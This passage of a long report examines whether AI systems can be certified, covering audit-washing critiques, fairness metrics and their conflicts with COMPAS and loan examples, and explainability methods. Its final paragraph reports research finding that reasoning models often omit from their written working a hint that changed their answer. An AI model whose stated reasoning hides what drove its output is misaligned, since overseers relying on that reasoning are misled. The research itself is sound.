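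To prevent decoupling, Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, qualified and independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. The Responsible AI Institute's 2022 scheme fell short of these conditions, since auditors worked from the developer's documents and returned once a year. Criteria that miss their purpose are harder to fix than decoupling. Cihon and colleagues rated none of four types of AI certification above "medium" for how well its criteria served its aims. These ratings are their own judgements and are not entirely consistent, since their summary rates third-party certification of AI systems "high" for accuracy while their discussion calls it "medium". Still, writers who favour certification evidently expected its criteria to succeed only partly.

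The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) makes the most direct case for starting certification early. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum set up the group, which worked on the subject for about two years. The paper explains that certifiers won't invest in methods and training until they expect customers, but customers can't ask for certificates that don't exist. Governments could solve this problem by announcing that they will favour certified systems when they buy AI. The group concedes that early certificates "will undoubtedly be incomplete", but expects them to raise standards anyway.

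Its larger concession is that draft standards for managing AI describe how an organisation should make decisions, but not what those decisions should aim for, such as safety, efficiency or profit. The group thinks only governments have the legitimacy to choose between these aims. If that is right, a private scheme owner that turns the OECD principles into 89 questions is making choices it has no mandate to make.

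Some of the group's contributors had a commercial interest in the answer, including those from the Responsible AI Institute, the accounting firm Ernst & Young and Armilla AI. The group presents Armilla's warranties for AI systems as an example of a useful complement to certificates. These interests are a reason to look harder at the claim that the field is nearly ready, though they don't refute the argument about timing.

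### The case that principles cannot be certified

The standard philosophical objection comes from Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He was writing about statements of principle and codes of ethics, so the last step below extends his argument to certificates:

1. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people hold conflicting views of what they require.
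2. Agreement on the words can therefore hide disagreement about what a developer should do.
3. Turning a principle into a requirement involves new value judgements at every stage. Each needs its own justification, because consensus on the principle doesn't carry over.
4. AI development has no proven method for making these judgements and few penalties for making them badly.
5. A certificate against broad principles therefore borrows the authority of an agreement that doesn't cover its contents.

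The third premise is the most damaging to a certificate that carries the OECD's name. The forty-seven governments and other adherents that endorsed the word "fairness" did not endorse giving three points to a team whose member knows discrimination law. A buyer who trusts the certificate because governments agreed on the principles is therefore relying on a judgment those governments never made.

Mittelstadt supports the fourth premise by comparing AI with medicine, whose four classic ethical principles closely resemble those now common in AI. Doctors have a shared aim in the patient's health, centuries of professional norms, tested ways to apply principles to cases, and boards and courts that can end a career. AI developers mostly answer to shareholders and need no licence. Mittelstadt warns that principles may provide only "false assurances" without penalties and bodies to enforce them.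 The comparison is now partly out of date, because the EU has since adopted the AI Act, which places binding duties on developers of high-risk systems, but the Act doesn't give legal force to a voluntary certificate.

*From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, found a similar gap between principles and practice. It compared the OECD principles with four other sets and called the consensus among them fragile, since they use different terms and may not mean the same things. It listed subjectivity and a lack of standardisation among the causes of the gap. Supporters of certification could fairly answer that they are offering standardisation. A scheme can make everyone use the same definition of fairness, but that definition may still be wrong.

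### How audits turn into paperwork

Another criticism is that auditing changes how organisations behave. In *The Audit Society*, Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, described how auditing spread rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, moving beyond company accounts into medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced this growth to political demands for accountability and argued that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver. An auditor who can't judge the work itself tends to check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then learns to produce what auditors can check, so a bank could pass because its records are in order while its loan model still wrongly refuses people. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, suggests that checking may reassure people whether or not it finds anything.

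Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), allows that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and may even add value. His earlier book is therefore better evidence that auditing can do harm than that it always does. The book also covers activities that have little in common besides being called audits. Lessons from audits of teachers may not apply to an assessor who runs ten thousand test cases through an AI model.

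Critics use the term "ethics washing" for proclaiming ethical principles to improve a reputation without acting on them, and "audit washing" for using a limited examination to suggest that a system has passed a thorough one. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The test did not address the main complaint against the company, which was about how it collected people's photographs.

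The people doing the audits have changed too. Journalists and academics did several of the best-known early audits without the developer's help, including ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that predicts reoffending. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, says this work galvanised advocacy, but that new policies have since created business for a fast-growing audit industry. Audit firms have clients to keep, so their incentives differ from a newspaper's.

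The most serious charge is that certificates do harm by displacing something better. Mittelstadt argues that companies' commitments to regulate themselves give policymakers a reason not to pass laws. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls current approaches to AI auditing potentially "actively harmful", partly because industry-led audits and standards undermine other efforts. Cases such as Clearview's show that companies can misuse an audit, but not how often they do or whether any government has ever dropped a law because a certificate existed.

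### Narrow claims and independent assessors

Raji and colleagues share much of this scepticism but think audits can work. They compared audit systems across finance, health, transport and environmental protection and found large differences in who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who reads the result. From this they draw a conditional argument:

1. An audit compares a product's behaviour with a stated expectation, so a vague expectation gives a result that nobody can interpret.
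2. If the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from the developer checking itself.
3. Many audit systems outside AI have reduced these problems with precise standards, rights of access, oversight of auditors and published results.
4. A certificate for an AI system can therefore be informative, if it meets similar conditions.

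They suggest starting from existing law to meet the first condition. An auditor can test whether an advertising platform breaks the ban on disparate treatment in the Fair Housing Act, the American law against housing discrimination, and stop once that is settled, whereas answering "Is there bias?" is an almost endless task.

Raji and colleagues use the market for environmental, social and governance (ESG) certificates as a warning, because one certificate can cover global warming, labour practices and executive pay. They fear that certificates this vague become "cheap talk", statements that a bad company can make as easily as a good one. In the hospital example, every careless tool would then pass and hospitals would go back to paying the average price. The OECD principles range from inequality and the environment to cybersecurity, so a certificate covering all five could be at least as vague.

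In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) offer a way to limit what a certificate claims. They borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car can drive safely. For other systems it would include the place, the users, the data and the task. A certificate for a loan model might then cover its use for salaried applicants in one country, but not a bank's use of it for self-employed applicants.

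Manheim and colleagues argue that external audits are better than internal ones but need credible standards, which industry can't supply on its own, so they propose boards to set them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that trust in auditors depends on professionalism and independence, which develop through long interaction between auditors and the people who rely on them. If that is right, a new scheme can't gain credibility just by requiring independence in its guidebook.

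These researchers agree more that audits should be independent than that they should be narrow. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim and colleagues, 2024 preprint) calls for audits of the entire development process, including ethical considerations and the involvement of affected people. That is far wider than one question about one housing law, and it brings back some of the value judgements that a narrow scope was supposed to avoid.

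Policy bodies have adopted parts of the position. In June 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against objectives the state defines. The Certification Working Group also wants clearer limits on what certificates cover. It warns that people often mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate, and that some already certify conformity using general guidance, such as NIST's risk framework, which was not written for that purpose. It proposes a joint certificate covering both the organisation and the specific system.

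### A proposal that crosses the lines

Papakonstantinou and colleagues start from the lemons argument, but they agree with the audit researchers that certifying procedures isn't enough. They distinguish "responsible AI", which concerns a developer's internal processes, from "trustworthy AI", which concerns results that an outsider can verify. They point out that a system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act's assessment for high-risk systems and the NIST framework without measurably benefiting anyone who uses it.

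They rated ten instruments as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The OECD principles and the OECD's 2026 guidance for companies, rated together, were strong on credibility but got "none" for market signalling, which means giving buyers something they can act on. ISO/IEC 42001 got "none" for impact. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve. The ratings are the team's own, but the last finding is easy to check against the documents and probably doesn't depend much on who did the rating.

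Their proposed certifier would have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, would examine systems in use as well as before release, and would face regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same result. An audit researcher could agree with all of this. But they also want certificates that let buyers rank systems by trustworthiness, with higher levels for those that demonstrate benefits. Their model is LEED, a rating system for green buildings that awards partial credit across categories such as energy, water and materials, so a building can earn a certificate without doing well in every category. This raises the compensation problem again, because someone would have to decide how large an improvement in access to credit would make up for a gap in error rates between groups.

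They answer the objection that nobody has the measurements such a scheme needs by pointing out that developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which the lowest level of certificate could rely on. Independent verification of these records would be better than taking the developer's word, but the developer would still have chosen what to test and record. The cheapest certificate, which would probably be the most common, could therefore end up close to the process-based kind they criticise.

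### How the sides answer one another

Supporters have a good reply to the charge of ethics washing. Developers can claim principles they don't follow because nobody checks, and Cihon and colleagues argue that an accurate certificate would make this harder. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) responds directly to Mittelstadt. It accepts that principles are vague but proposes using them as a "North Star" for auditors, who can work out how a system might violate a company's declared principles and check before release. Mittelstadt himself recommends independent ethical auditing and licences for developers of high-risk systems, and he contributed to the working group's report. He objects to principles that have no institutions behind them, so his argument leaves room for certificates backed by institutions.

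Critics can answer that the lemons argument depends on buyers agreeing about what quality is. Buyers can agree on whether a used car starts, but a bank and a refused applicant may disagree about what makes a loan model fair. The argument also depends on buyers knowing how reliable the certificate is. If the hospitals in the earlier example believed the certificate was never wrong, they would pay $100,000 for every certified tool, including carelessly built ones that used to cost them $60,000.

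Audit researchers would say that auditors can avoid the disagreement about meaning by asking a narrow question. Legislators and courts have already defined housing discrimination, so an auditor can apply their definition without settling what fairness is. This works only where such a law exists, and parts of the OECD principles, such as explaining outputs "where feasible and useful", have no equally precise legal counterpart in many countries.

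The critics' strongest point is that narrow tests have blind spots too. Clearview's claim was very narrow. Raji and colleagues also describe how NIST, a government agency with no product to sell, tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them in 2019, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. NIST's tests were precise, but they had missed one of the most important facts about the technology because nobody had asked about demographic differences. Raji and colleagues propose letting more outsiders choose what audits examine, and setting up a national system where people can report harm from algorithms, so that auditors know where to look.

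Supporters also have a practical objection to narrow certificates, because a hospital can't read forty test reports before buying a tool. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of them with technical jobs, about simple AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The interviewees generally liked them, and one said a label would help them decide immediately. But the labels covered quantities such as accuracy and energy use, which are much easier to measure than fairness. Trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and who stood behind it. Fischer and colleagues also report mixed results from earlier experiments on whether labels raise trust at all. If a certificate did raise trust in a system, that would be good only if the system deserved it.

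### The factual questions underneath

Much of this disagreement would remain whatever the evidence showed, because people will still differ over what fairness requires. But each side also relies on testable factual assumptions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can an assessor measure fairness, explainability and robustness well enough to separate better systems from worse ones? | Certificates can help buyers choose, at least for the qualities that pass this test | The lemons argument fails, because careless systems pass as easily as careful ones |
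| Do questionnaires change what developers do? | A scheme can be worthwhile even if its scores are poor measures, because answering the questions improves the system | Power's description fits, and certification mostly adds documents |
| Do assessors report what they find when the developer pays them? | Private schemes can work with modest oversight | Someone other than the developer has to choose and pay the assessor |

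Some evidence on the second question is encouraging. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in which certified companies tended to have better environmental practices and results. This could also be because cleaner companies are more likely to seek certification. Mittelstadt cites research in which having a code of ethics had no detectable effect on conduct unless the organisation enforced it and built it into its culture.

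The answers also depend on one another. Suppose a test caught every careless diagnostic tool, but assessors who wanted repeat business overlooked half of the failures. Half of the careless tools would get certificates, which is above the one-third limit in the hospital example, so the careful developers would leave the market. The same would happen if a scrupulous assessor used a test that missed half of the careless tools.

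## Whether fairness can be scored

An assessor can test an AI system for fairness directly, instead of awarding points for training or expertise. Most statistical measures of fairness compare two groups by how often the system selects their members or makes errors about them. Two assessors with the same data will calculate the same numbers, so reliability is less of a problem than with a questionnaire. But a system can pass one measure and fail another, and the developer usually can't fix that by improving the system.

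### Three measures

Suppose a bank's model predicts which loan applicants would default, and the bank refuses everyone the model flags. An assessor could require any of the following:

- Equal selection rates: the bank approves the same share of applicants from each group.
- Equal error rates: the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people it flags among those who would have repaid. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share it fails to flag among those who would default.
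- Equal precision: of the people the model flags, the same share in each group would really have defaulted.

Applicants who would have repaid have most reason to care about the false positive rate, which is their chance of being wrongly refused. A loan officer may care more about precision, because if it differs between groups, a flag indicates a different risk of default depending on the applicant's group. Equal selection rates appeal to people who doubt that the records behind the predictions were fair.

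### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark for selection rates comes from American employment law. Under 1978 guidelines used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies, a selection rate for any group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, the ratio is 70 percent, which is below the 80 percent mark.

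The guidelines don't treat this ratio as a complete test of fairness. An employer that falls below four-fifths can defend its selection method by showing that the method is valid for the job. Agencies can also find adverse impact above four-fifths if the difference is statistically and practically significant. They can disregard a low ratio if it is based on small numbers. For example, an employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 60 percent, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 80 percent. A certifier that used only the threshold would leave out these qualifications.

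The agencies also usually looked at the hiring process as a whole, and generally didn't examine the separate stages if the final result showed no adverse impact. A screening tool that disadvantaged women could therefore go unexamined if later interviews favoured women, which is another form of compensation.

The rule has since lost much of its official support. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from federal hiring rules. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

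The underlying law hasn't changed. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained before the vote that rescission would leave employers liable for unjustified disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. Some jurisdictions, including New York City, also require bias audits of hiring tools. Audit researchers want certifiers to take their definitions from existing law, but certifiers that do so may lose the official benchmark even though the legal duty still applies.

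### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from the definitions. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who would default. PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the miss rate.

1. In a group of N applicants, pN would default. The model catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
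2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 80 percent precision, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two numbers gives the false positives. Dividing the result by the (1 − p)N people who would have repaid gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are identical. Their false positive rates must then differ if their base rates do.

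Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would default. The model has a precision of 80 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent for both groups. In group A, it catches 400 of the 500 defaulters and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who would have repaid, a false positive rate of 20 percent. In group B, it catches 160 of the 200 defaulters and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 people who would have repaid, a rate of 5 percent. A creditworthy applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one from group B.

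This model passes on precision and fails on error rates. It also fails on selection rates, because the bank approves 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, a ratio of 62.5 percent. The bank could change its decisions to pass a different test, but that has costs too:

| What the bank does | Refused (A / B) | Precision (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Miss rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
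| Refuses everyone the model flags | 500 / 200 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 20% / 20% |
| Wrongly refuses more of group B, to equalise error rates | 500 / 320 | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Refuses a random 200 of the 500 people flagged in group A | 200 / 200 | 80% / 80% | 8% / 5% | 68% / 20% |

In the second row, the bank passes the error-rate test by wrongly refusing another 120 people in group B, which helps nobody in group A. In the third, it passes the tests for selection rates and precision, but lends to 240 people in group A whom the model had correctly identified as likely to default. A scheme that gave points for passing these tests would reward the bank for both changes.

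*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability. Its three conditions are that a score of 30 percent means a 30 percent chance of default in each group, that people who default have the same average score in each group, and that people who repay do too. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the model with a human loan officer wouldn't avoid it.

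### How much the conflict matters in practice

A certifier doesn't have to demand exact equality. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible measures if the requirements are relaxed slightly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real-world datasets in which the theoretical results often overstated the practical trade-offs. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. These findings are compatible because how close prediction must be to perfect, or base rates to equal, depends on how much deviation from the conditions is tolerated.

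Suppose the bank in the loan example used a stricter cut-off for flagging people in group A, so that it wrongly refused 50 people instead of 100 but missed 150 defaulters instead of 100. Group A's precision would be 87.5 percent, its false positive rate 10 percent and its miss rate 30 percent. Each of these figures would be within ten points of group B's. The bank would pass on both precision and error rates under a scheme with a ten-point tolerance, but fail on both under one with a five-point tolerance. The selection ratio would still be only 75 percent, and using a separate cut-off for each group may be illegal.

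If the base rates were 22 and 20 percent instead, and precision and miss rates were equal, the groups' false positive rates would differ by less than one percentage point. The impossibility results therefore matter most where base rates differ a lot between groups.

Adding more measures doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness in general. The proof treats the difference between two groups' data as having many dimensions, and each criterion measures that difference in only one direction. A system can therefore pass every check while the groups still differ in a direction that nobody checked. Unlike the earlier results, this holds even when base rates are equal.

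An unchecked difference between groups need not be unjust or even relevant to the decision, so the theorem is less damaging than it may sound. Smola and Smola also show that the worst possible remaining difference shrinks as an assessor adds well-chosen criteria. Under one plausible set of their assumptions, doubling the number of criteria halves that difference. But this applies to the mathematically best criteria, which an ordinary checklist is unlikely to contain.

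### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this theory grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

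| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of recorded reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that precision was similar for both groups. ProPublica replied that about 60 percent of the higher-risk defendants in each group did go on to reoffend, but that the unequal errors were still a serious disparity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right, because they were measuring different things.

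Chouldechova's identity suggests that base rates account for roughly three-quarters of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, at the average for all defendants, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often. Northpointe could have reduced that part without giving up equal precision, so the arithmetic was only a partial defence.

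Combining the measures into a single score would not have settled the dispute. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) calculated the overall value of COMPAS from two accuracy measures and one fairness measure, using many weights. COMPAS scored highest when all the weight was on the fairness measure, equal opportunity, even though the same analysis reproduced ProPublica's finding of significant unfairness to Black defendants. A buyer who saw only the total might think fairness was the tool's strength.

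### The choices behind a score

Even after choosing a measure, an assessor has to decide which groups to compare. COMPAS had similar precision for Black and white defendants but not for men and women. According to ProPublica, 61.2 percent of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) focused on Hispanic defendants, whom the original dispute had largely left out, and reported evidence of disparate impact.

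Results for whole groups can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications each from white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and hires 30, 50, 50 and 30 of them. Men and women have the same selection rate, 40 percent, and so do white and Black applicants. But the employer hires Black women at only 60 percent of the rate for Black men. Checking every combination soon leaves too little data for each one, since two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, or an average of 25 people each in a sample of 1,000.

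The choice of outcome matters as much. ProPublica wanted to measure reoffending but had records of arrests and charges. Suppose 30 percent of each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 50 percent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 24 and 15 percent, so a tool's fairness measures could appear to conflict even though the groups reoffend at the same rate. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) adds that people can return to custody for violations that aren't crimes, which hides when or whether they would have reoffended.

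A lender can see whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. It therefore can't calculate its false positive rate, the number that matters most to a wrongly refused applicant, from its own files without further assumptions. Selection rates don't require this information, so they are easier to audit, but that doesn't make them a better measure of fairness.

The result can change with the sample even when the system stays the same. ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and based its error rates on the 7,214 with enough follow-up. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later found an important problem in how ProPublica had built its two-year samples. In the loan example, a sample with twice as many defaulters from group B would raise the model's precision for that group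 from 80 to 89 percent but leave its error rates unchanged. A certifier would need to check that the sample resembles the people the bank will use the model on.

ProPublica got its data through a public records request, so it didn't depend on Northpointe's cooperation. Such independence was unusual. A 2013 review that ProPublica cites covered 19 American risk tools and found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the tool's developers. A developer who supplies the data for an audit can influence its result. The choice of cut-off can also affect the result. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the disparity in false positives grew to about three to one.

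### Language models and agents

All of these measures rely on counting decisions, and a language model often doesn't make one. Suppose the bank replaces its loan form with a chatbot. An assessor could send the same question a thousand times under names associated with different groups, and count how often the chatbot mentions the cheapest loan. If it did so in 60 percent of replies to one group and 50 percent of replies to another, the ratio would be 83 percent, enough to pass a four-fifths test. But the count wouldn't reflect any differences in tone, in detail or in how strongly the replies discouraged people from applying.

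The assessor could have people or another language model rate the replies. Either way, the scheme owner would have to show that the ratings were reliable and valid, which is the subject of *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. The result would also depend on the questions. A chatbot that treats everyone alike when they ask about interest rates may not do so when they ask what to do about a missed payment.

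Agents are also hard to score because they make many small decisions. Suppose a hiring agent screens applicants in five stages, and at each stage the pass rate for women is 95 percent of the rate for men. Each stage passes the four-fifths test, but over all five, women pass at 77 percent of the men's rate (0.95 to the fifth power), which fails the test. An assessor who tested only the individual stages would miss this, and testing only the final result wouldn't show which stage to fix.

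Certifying an underlying model once would be much cheaper than certifying every product built on it. Smola and Smola give a reason to doubt that this could work for fairness. They studied whether a developer can make every system built on a model fair by removing group information from the features the model passes on. When base rates differ between groups, features that contain no group information overall and none among people with the same outcome are also useless for predicting that outcome. A developer can remove some of the information instead, but the more useful the features remain, the less fairness they can guarantee. A bank that builds a loan predictor on a certified language model would still have to test the predictor for fairness.

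### Naming the measure

Supporters of certification can answer that a certificate can claim fairness on one named measure, rather than in general, and explain why that measure suits the use. A certificate for the loan model could state that the false positive rates for men and women differ by no more than three percentage points among salaried applicants in one country, and that the bank chose this measure because wrongful refusal is the main harm. Another assessor could check the claim with suitable data. Smola and Smola's theorem doesn't rule this out, since an assessor can certify a specific notion of fairness for a score by checking it at every cut-off.

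This is a good answer about measurement, and it lets a buyer reject a certificate that uses the wrong measure. But the justification has to concern the actual use, because the same numbers can mean different things in different settings. Chouldechova points out that a high risk score sometimes leads to a stricter penalty and sometimes to help intended to prevent reoffending. A high false positive rate burdens a group in the first case but may give it extra support in the second. She therefore calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

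Someone also has to decide which mistakes matter more. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. A county that accepts the higher figure will flag many more people than one that accepts the lower. Neither statistics nor the OECD's text can determine which figure is right, and defendants might reject both.

A developer may also calculate every measure and then choose the one its system passes. Northpointe would have chosen precision, and its certificate would have been accurate. A scheme owner can limit this risk by choosing the measure before testing and by publishing the results for the other measures too. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about COMPAS. They consider it crucial that a risk score means the same thing in each group, but say it may still be important to know which other conditions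 the score violates.

With these precautions, a certificate can give reliable information about a particular disparity, and a buyer can compare two loan models tested in the same way. The certificate can't provide a general fairness score, because that score would depend on weights that the people affected have no reason to agree with. Calling a system "fair" without qualification can mean, at most, that an assessor looked for certain differences between certain groups and found none above a chosen limit.

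## Whether explainability can be scored

Unlike fairness, explainability has no standard statistical measures, partly because people use the word for several different things. A bank could satisfy one meaning completely and another not at all, so its score depends on which meaning the scheme owner had in mind.

### What the word covers

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes models that people can understand directly from explanations produced afterwards. Understanding a model directly might mean working through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, knowing what each input and weight represents, or knowing how its training procedure behaves. An explanation produced afterwards, such as a list of similar past cases, can be useful without showing how the model works.

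Even a simple type of model can be hard to follow. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but nobody can take in several hundred inputs at once. The weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

The OECD's text never asks for a simple model, but it does ask for the other three things in this table:

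| Meaning | In principle 1.3? | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to follow | No | Whether a person can work out a decision by hand |
| An explanation of an output | Yes, "where feasible and useful" | Whether the explanation matches what drove the output |
| Disclosure that AI is in use | Yes | Whether people dealing with the system receive the notice |
| Information for challenging an output | Yes, with no exception for feasibility | Whether people can find an error and get it corrected |

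The 2024 revision further separated explaining a decision from enabling people to challenge it. The 2019 version called for plain information on the factors and logic behind an outcome so that people could challenge it. The revision moved this information to the clause on understanding outputs and called for it only where feasible. A bank that calls explanation infeasible still owes refused applicants information they can use to challenge the decision, but the text no longer specifies what information.

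Lipton considers a decision contestable only if its explanation contains claims that could turn out to be false, and there is a way to dispute them and change the decision if they are. "You missed a payment in March" meets the first condition, but "you did not meet our lending criteria" does not, because it gives the applicant nothing to check.

### How feature attribution works

Many explanations of complex models rely on feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to a decision. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, which is based on game theory, takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs.

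These methods can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose a bank gives two points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts five for every missed payment, and approves anyone who scores at least 3. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has one missed payment scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant earns $40,000, has 0.2 missed payments and scores 7.

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Largest factor |
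|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (effect of one more unit) | +2 | −5 | Missed payments |
| Gradient times input (share of the score) | +6 | −5 | Income |
| SHAP (difference from the average applicant) | −2 | −4 | Missed payments |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient times input counts income in the applicant's favour because it earned six points, while SHAP counts it against the applicant because the average applicant earned eight points for income. A bank that had to name the factors behind a refusal could therefore list income or leave it out, depending on its software.

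### Two early tests of attribution methods

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether some of these explanations depended on the model. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. In one check, the researchers replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained model. If a map shows what a model has learned, it should change a great deal in both checks.

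Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the model's weights were random. Those maps looked much like the output of a classical edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the maps' signed values no longer correlated with the original ones. An assessor judging by eye could have accepted those maps as explanations of a model that had lost most of what it had learned.

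Later work complicated these verdicts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated check that uses images combining several objects, and guided backpropagation passes it. The paper also cites research that found that the metrics for judging whether explanations are faithful are unreliable. Passing such a check doesn't prove much, because a method that turned the model's weights into meaningless patterns would also give different pictures for different weights.

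Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on four datasets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them (84 percent) said they often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

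The experiments confirmed this. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement on the five most important inputs looked better, but the data had only seven inputs, so any two lists of five had to share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on the German loan data, which had twenty inputs. For images, the results depended on the level of detail. LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods showed almost no correlation pixel by pixel (0.001).

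Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. Certifying that a system uses SHAP, an explanation tool, therefore does not show that its explanations are right.

If a scheme owner responded by giving points for agreement between explanation methods, a developer could raise the score by training for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) showed how to make agreement part of a model's training and adjust its level. Two methods that agree can also both be wrong.

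### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, and reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. Researchers usually test this working by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that a wrong answer is correct. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its working mentions the hint. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

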